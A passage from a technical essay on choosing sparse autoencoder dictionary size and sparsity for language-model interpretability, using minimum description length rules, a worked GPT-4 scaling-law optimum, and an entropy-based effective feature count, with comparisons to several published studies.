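If a dictionary contains the n most common features, the best average k is the total average number of active features minus T(n), the same sum that appears in the recovery principle. Since T(n) shrinks as n grows, the best k should rise with dictionary size and then level off. If a = 0.5, for example, the gap between the best k and its limit halves each time n quadruples. For large dictionaries, the best k may therefore be nearly independent of n.

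Researchers could look for this levelling off by repeating the search for k at several dictionary sizes. If they found it, they would know that the missing features are rarely active, but not how many there are. A billion missing features that each occurred once in a trillion tokens would raise the best k by only 0.001.

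## Can a cost rule pick the dictionary size?

A cost rule can pick a dictionary size where error alone can't, because it counts the size of the dictionary as well as the error. The best-developed rule measures everything in bits and picks the size with the lowest total. That size depends on how much data the dictionary has to describe. Applied to the GPT-4 scaling law, such a rule picks about 57 million latents for 40 billion tokens, but only about 1 million for 400 million tokens.

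### Counting everything in bits

Suppose one person has a set of activations and wants to send them to another. The sender can send the dictionary once and then, for each activation, list the active latents, their values and the remaining error. The total number of bits is the description length, and the minimum description length principle is to prefer the shortest description.

A larger dictionary leaves less reconstruction error to encode, but the dictionary takes more bits to describe, and each active latent takes more bits to identify. The total number of bits can therefore have a minimum even if the error keeps falling as the dictionary grows.

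Researchers at Anthropic suggested this rule for language models in May 2023, in their Transformer Circuits Thread. To find all the features without splitting a true feature into many parts, they proposed defining features as the simplest factorisation of the activations. Error alone may not be enough to identify the right number of features. In another note there, about networks trained to read handwritten digits, they had hoped for an "elbow" in the error as the number of features grew, but found none. Low error required either about as many features as there were examples in the dataset, or many features active at once.

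### Three answers for one photograph

The idea is older than SAEs. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (Ramírez and Sapiro, 2011) used it to choose dictionaries for small square patches of photographs. The rule counts the bits needed for the dictionary, the codes and the error, and lets each patch have its own number of active entries.

They tested three ways of searching for the shortest description of one photograph of boats:

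| Search method | Entries in the dictionary | Bits per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Start with 250 entries and remove the least used | 170 | 5.13 |
| Add entries one at a time, retraining fully each time | 34 | 5.19 |
| Add entries one at a time, retraining briefly | 20 | 5.22 |

Under the rule, 170 entries is the best of the three sizes. But the description lengths differ by less than 2%, even though the largest dictionary has more than eight times as many entries as the smallest. A slightly worse search therefore gives a very different size, and none of these searches is certain to find the true minimum.

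### Description length for SAEs

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, brought the rule to SAEs. They give a rough upper bound on the bits needed for one activation:

description length ≲ k × (B + log₂ n)

Here B is the number of bits for each active latent's value. For a set of GPT-2 SAEs with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and B = 7, the bound is 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 numbers in the activation at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. This comparison overstates the SAE's advantage, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance.

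They also considered an extreme dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens and only one active. They calculated that it needs 13,993 bits, but they multiplied the two terms in the bracket, which the formula says to add. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits. The SAE still needs the fewest bits, though by a much smaller margin.

The bound leaves out the bits needed to state the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that this number is fixed, so it becomes negligible when there is a lot of data. That is true for a dictionary of fixed size, since stating 25,000 latents adds only about 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens. But the argument fails if the dictionary can grow with the data. A dictionary that stored every one of those billion activations as its own latent would need only 37 bits to identify the right one, so it would score better on the bound than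 any ordinary SAE. Stating that dictionary would take another 5,376 bits per token, as many as sending the activations directly.

In their main experiment, Ayonrinde and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring every SAE to reach the same error on held-out images. They trained SAEs of different sizes and sparsities on pictures of handwritten digits, rounded the latents' values to about 5 bits, and calculated the description length from how often each latent took each value. Very sparse, wide SAEs learned latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, while dense, narrow ones learned small fragments. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents represented pen strokes that could appear in several digits.

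This is encouraging because the rule wasn't designed to find strokes, but it is a small test on images, where people already know roughly what the parts should be. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that the Anthropic researchers had seen the total information "bounce" at the correct number of features in artificial data, and report a similar bounce in their image test. No comparable sweep establishes a best size for a large language model.

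### The code matters too

Using the rule can also prevent some of the compound latents that result from optimizing for sparsity. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare an SAE that has one latent for each of two on-or-off features, A and B, to an SAE that adds a third latent for inputs containing both. Adding the third latent always reduces the average number of active latents, but it doesn't always save bits.

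Suppose A and B each occur on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, two latents take 0.938 bits per input, and adding a third for the combination raises the total to 0.954, so the rule leaves it out. If A and B occur together on 5% of inputs, adding the third latent lowers the total from 0.938 to 0.859 bits, so the rule includes it. The rule gives a combination its own latent when the combination is common enough.

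The answer can depend on how the sender writes the code. In the earlier example, every input had one of ten colours and one of ten shapes, and either 20 simple latents or 100 compounds rebuilt the data exactly. Naming two latents out of 20 takes 7.57 bits per input, while naming one out of 100 takes 6.64. If the data have 20 dimensions and each weight takes 16 bits, stating the 80 extra latents takes 25,600 bits. The 20 simple latents therefore use fewer bits in total up to about 28,000 inputs, and the 100 compounds use fewer after that.

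A sender who knows that every input has one colour and one shape can name them separately, which also takes 6.64 bits. The compounds then save no bits, so the rule picks 20 latents however much data there is. The rule therefore finds the 20 parts reliably only if the code already reflects how the parts combine.

Description length and sparsity also favour different ways of encoding broad and narrow features. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that if every bird is an animal, sending "animal" first, and "bird" only when "animal" is present, always takes fewer bits than using separate latents for birds and for other animals. Sparsity favours the separate latents, which is the arrangement behind feature absorption.

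### A worked optimum for GPT-4

The scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 can illustrate how such an optimum would behave, though the illustration extrapolates far beyond the dictionaries they trained. It assumes 32 active latents, an activation dimension d of 4,096 and 16 bits per decoder weight.

It also assumes that the error is Gaussian and spread evenly over all the dimensions. A standard code for such errors spends half the logarithm of the error on each dimension, plus a constant that depends on the precision. Counting in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), the part of the cost per token that changes with n is:

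(d/2) × ln L(n) + k × ln n + n × d × 16 × ln 2 / T

L(n) is the normalised error and T is the number of tokens the dictionary describes. The first term is the cost of the error, the second is the cost of naming the active latents, and the third is each token's share of the cost of stating the dictionary.

At the minimum, a small percentage increase in n must save as much on the error as it adds to the other two terms. Differentiating with respect to ln n gives:

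(d/2) × α × r(n) = k + n × d × 16 × ln 2 / T

where r(n) is the reducible share of the error. With k = 32, α is 0.163, so the left-hand side is about 333 × r(n). At 57 million latents the reducible error is 0.082 and the floor is 0.199, which makes r(n) about 0.29 and the left-hand side 97. For 40 billion tokens the right-hand side is 32 + 65, also 97.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the optimum a long way:

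| Assumptions | Cheapest dictionary |
|---|---|
| As above, with 40 billion tokens | 57 million latents |
| 8 bits per weight instead of 16 | 103 million |
| k = 128 instead of 32 | 4.3 million |
| Error spread over 1,000 dimensions instead of 4,096 | 1.8 million |
| 400 million tokens | 1 million |
| 10 trillion tokens | 5 billion |
| Unlimited tokens | 240 billion |
| 40 billion tokens, no floor | 265 million |
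| Unlimited tokens, no floor | No limit |

With unlimited tokens, stating the dictionary adds nothing to the description length per token, so only the length of the latents' names limits the dictionary's size. The optimum is then finite only because of the fitted floor. As the reducible error shrinks, each further percentage cut in it becomes a smaller percentage cut in the total error, until the saving no longer offsets the longer names. Without a floor, a given percentage increase in n would always save 333 times that percentage and add only 32 times that percentage in longer names, so a larger dictionary would always give a shorter description.

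Even 240 billion would not be a count of features, because about 10% of the error would still be reducible at that size, and the formula therefore implies that there would be more to find. The rule would stop there because naming another latent would add more to the total than the lower error would save. The 240 billion figure also depends on the floor, which may consist mostly of noise or curvature, and on a formula fitted to dictionaries more than ten thousand times smaller.

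The optimum for 40 billion tokens is also shallow. Halving the dictionary adds about 15 nats per token to the code length and doubling it adds about 23, while naming the 32 active latents alone takes about 490. As with the photograph of boats, a small change in the code could move the optimal dictionary size a lot while changing the total code length only a little.

### Follow-ups that choose something else

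Later researchers have mostly used description length to compare kinds of SAE, not to choose n. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging interpretability research, treats brevity as one virtue of an explanation and, for SAEs, measures it by the number of bits needed to describe the latents.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, do count the dictionary. They studied DINOv3, a vision model, using dictionaries in which latents come in blocks that switch on together. They spread the dictionary's cost over the N tokens it describes and use ½ log₂ N bits for each of its free parameters, since more data justify more precise weights. (The same formula gives 17.6 bits for 40 billion tokens, close to the 16 assumed for GPT-4.)

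Fel and colleagues couldn't use reconstruction to choose the best design, because it improved whenever they added blocks, enlarged them or let more of them be active. They used description length instead. For one type of block, descriptions were shortest with two to four dimensions per block, and the best number fell slightly as the dictionary grew. For another type, descriptions were shortest with one to three. Description length changed little near these minima, and Fel and colleagues trust the general preference for small blocks more than any exact number. They compared dictionaries of 4,096 to 32,768 blocks but didn't use description length to choose between those sizes.

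Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, give a reason to doubt that the shortest code contains the right latents. Their analysis assumes that the sender and receiver already share the dictionary, so it considers only the number of active latents and the size of the error. They prove that requiring each latent to match a single concept never improves the best possible tradeoff between the two, and can worsen it. In one demonstration, they trained an SAE with three latents, two of them active, on data containing four concepts. Each latent initially matched nearly one concept, but training turned the latents into mixtures because mixtures gave a lower error.

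Penalizing the number of bits needed to describe the dictionary would not necessarily prevent this. An SAE with three mixed latents takes as many bits to describe as one with three clean latents, so the rule would still select whichever has the lower error. Minimizing description length can therefore determine a dictionary's size and still leave it with the wrong latents.

### The effective number of features

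A different approach is to train a large dictionary and count how much of it the model really uses. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* does this with entropy. It takes the total activation of all latents over many inputs and calculates the share p_i that belongs to each latent. The effective number of features is then:

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

If 100 latents have equal shares, F is 100. If four latents have shares of one half, one quarter, one eighth and one eighth, F is about 3.4. A latent that rarely fires adds almost nothing, so F can be much smaller than the number of live latents. In one layer of the small language model Pythia 70M, about 21,000 latents fired, but the effective number was 5,600. (The same paper also gives a peak of about 10,000 for this layer.)

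The measure F worked well on toy networks that squeezed 20 features into five neurons. Across 100 such networks, values calculated from SAEs had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values taken from the networks' weights. A high correlation means F ranks networks correctly, but its count for each one could still be wrong.

F is the number of features counted in the coastline comparison. It levelled off as the dictionary grew, unless the L1 penalty was too weak. The network tested received 12 bits in three groups of four, along with an instruction saying which group to check. It had to report whether that group contained an odd number of ones, which limited how many meaningful features it could need. At an L1 penalty of 10, the SAE suppressed features altogether.

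A plateau requires enough pressure towards sparsity, but too much pressure removes real features. In the toy task, researchers can tell which plateau is sensible because they designed it. They have no such check on a language model. The paper recommends using F to compare networks measured in the same way, not as an absolute count.

A plateau in F also doesn't necessarily give the number of features, because F can level off even when there are infinitely many. In the earlier example of people's names, the i-th most common name appeared in 1/(i(i+1)) of the inputs and the list never ended. F is 4.2 for a dictionary of the 9 most common names, 7.0 for 99 names, 7.6 for 999, and 7.7 for all of them. It converges because the rare names account for so little of the total.

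### The whole dictionary and a single input

The number of latents active on one input is more likely to converge than the number in the dictionary. In the example of names, every input contains exactly one name, however long the list of names is. More generally, the average number of features per input is the sum of the feature frequencies, so if the frequencies fall quickly enough for that sum to be finite, the average is finite even when the list of features is endless.

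Mencattini and colleagues derive a simple version of this. They assume that the concepts are perpendicular and equally strong, and that each latent matches one concept. The average number of active latents plus the average squared error then equals the average number of concepts in an input. For example, if inputs contain five concepts on average but only four latents are active on average, the error is 1. Adding latents for the missing concepts raises the number of active latents to five and lowers the error to zero. Any latents added after that stay inactive.

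This fits the earlier argument that the best k rises with dictionary size and then levels off. The value at which it levels off measures how much the model represents at one moment, not how many different things it can represent in total.

Description length may not find the right level either. In the GPT-4 illustration, if each active latent's value takes another 7 bits, the total description length at the best dictionary size is almost the same for 16 and 32 active latents (k). It is about 320 nats per token higher at k = 64 and about 1,140 higher at k = 128. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs of mixed latents in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B whenever k was below about 200. The numbers aren't directly comparable across models, but they suggest that the k with the shortest description could be well below the k at which latents separate cleanly.

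### Objective, but relative to what?

The optimal dictionary size depends on the data and the precision, but it is not arbitrary. Once researchers agree on the tokens to encode, the coding scheme and the acceptable error, any of them can check which size gives the shortest description. Similarly, a coastline has a definite length when measured with a one-kilometre ruler.

A researcher's purpose can also settle some of the choices. Fel and colleagues degraded DINOv3's activations to see how much error different tasks could tolerate. Performance at classifying images and outlining objects hardly fell when about 20% of the variance was lost. Depth estimation could lose only about 10% and still keep 95% of its accuracy. A researcher who wants to explain how the model classifies images therefore has a good reason to accept an error of 20%.

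The size a cost rule picks depends on the data and the purpose as well as the model. In the illustration, describing GPT-4's activations on 40 billion tokens instead of 400 million makes the dictionary the rule picks 57 times larger, although GPT-4 itself has not changed. Setting T to the number of tokens the model was trained on would tie the answer more closely to the model, but the researcher would still have to choose the code and the precision. Ramírez and Sapiro make the related point that the principle behind the rule treats a probability model as a tool for describing data, not as a claim about the data's true nature.

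The rule could still identify a number that depends only on the model. If the model had exactly 5 million features, and each had one latent that reconstructed it perfectly, the optimum would rise as T grew and then stay at 5 million, because the rule would penalize further latents and they would not reduce the error. Researchers could test for this by repeating the calculation on increasingly large samples of text, with the code and precision fixed, and checking whether the best size stops changing while they can still train larger dictionaries.
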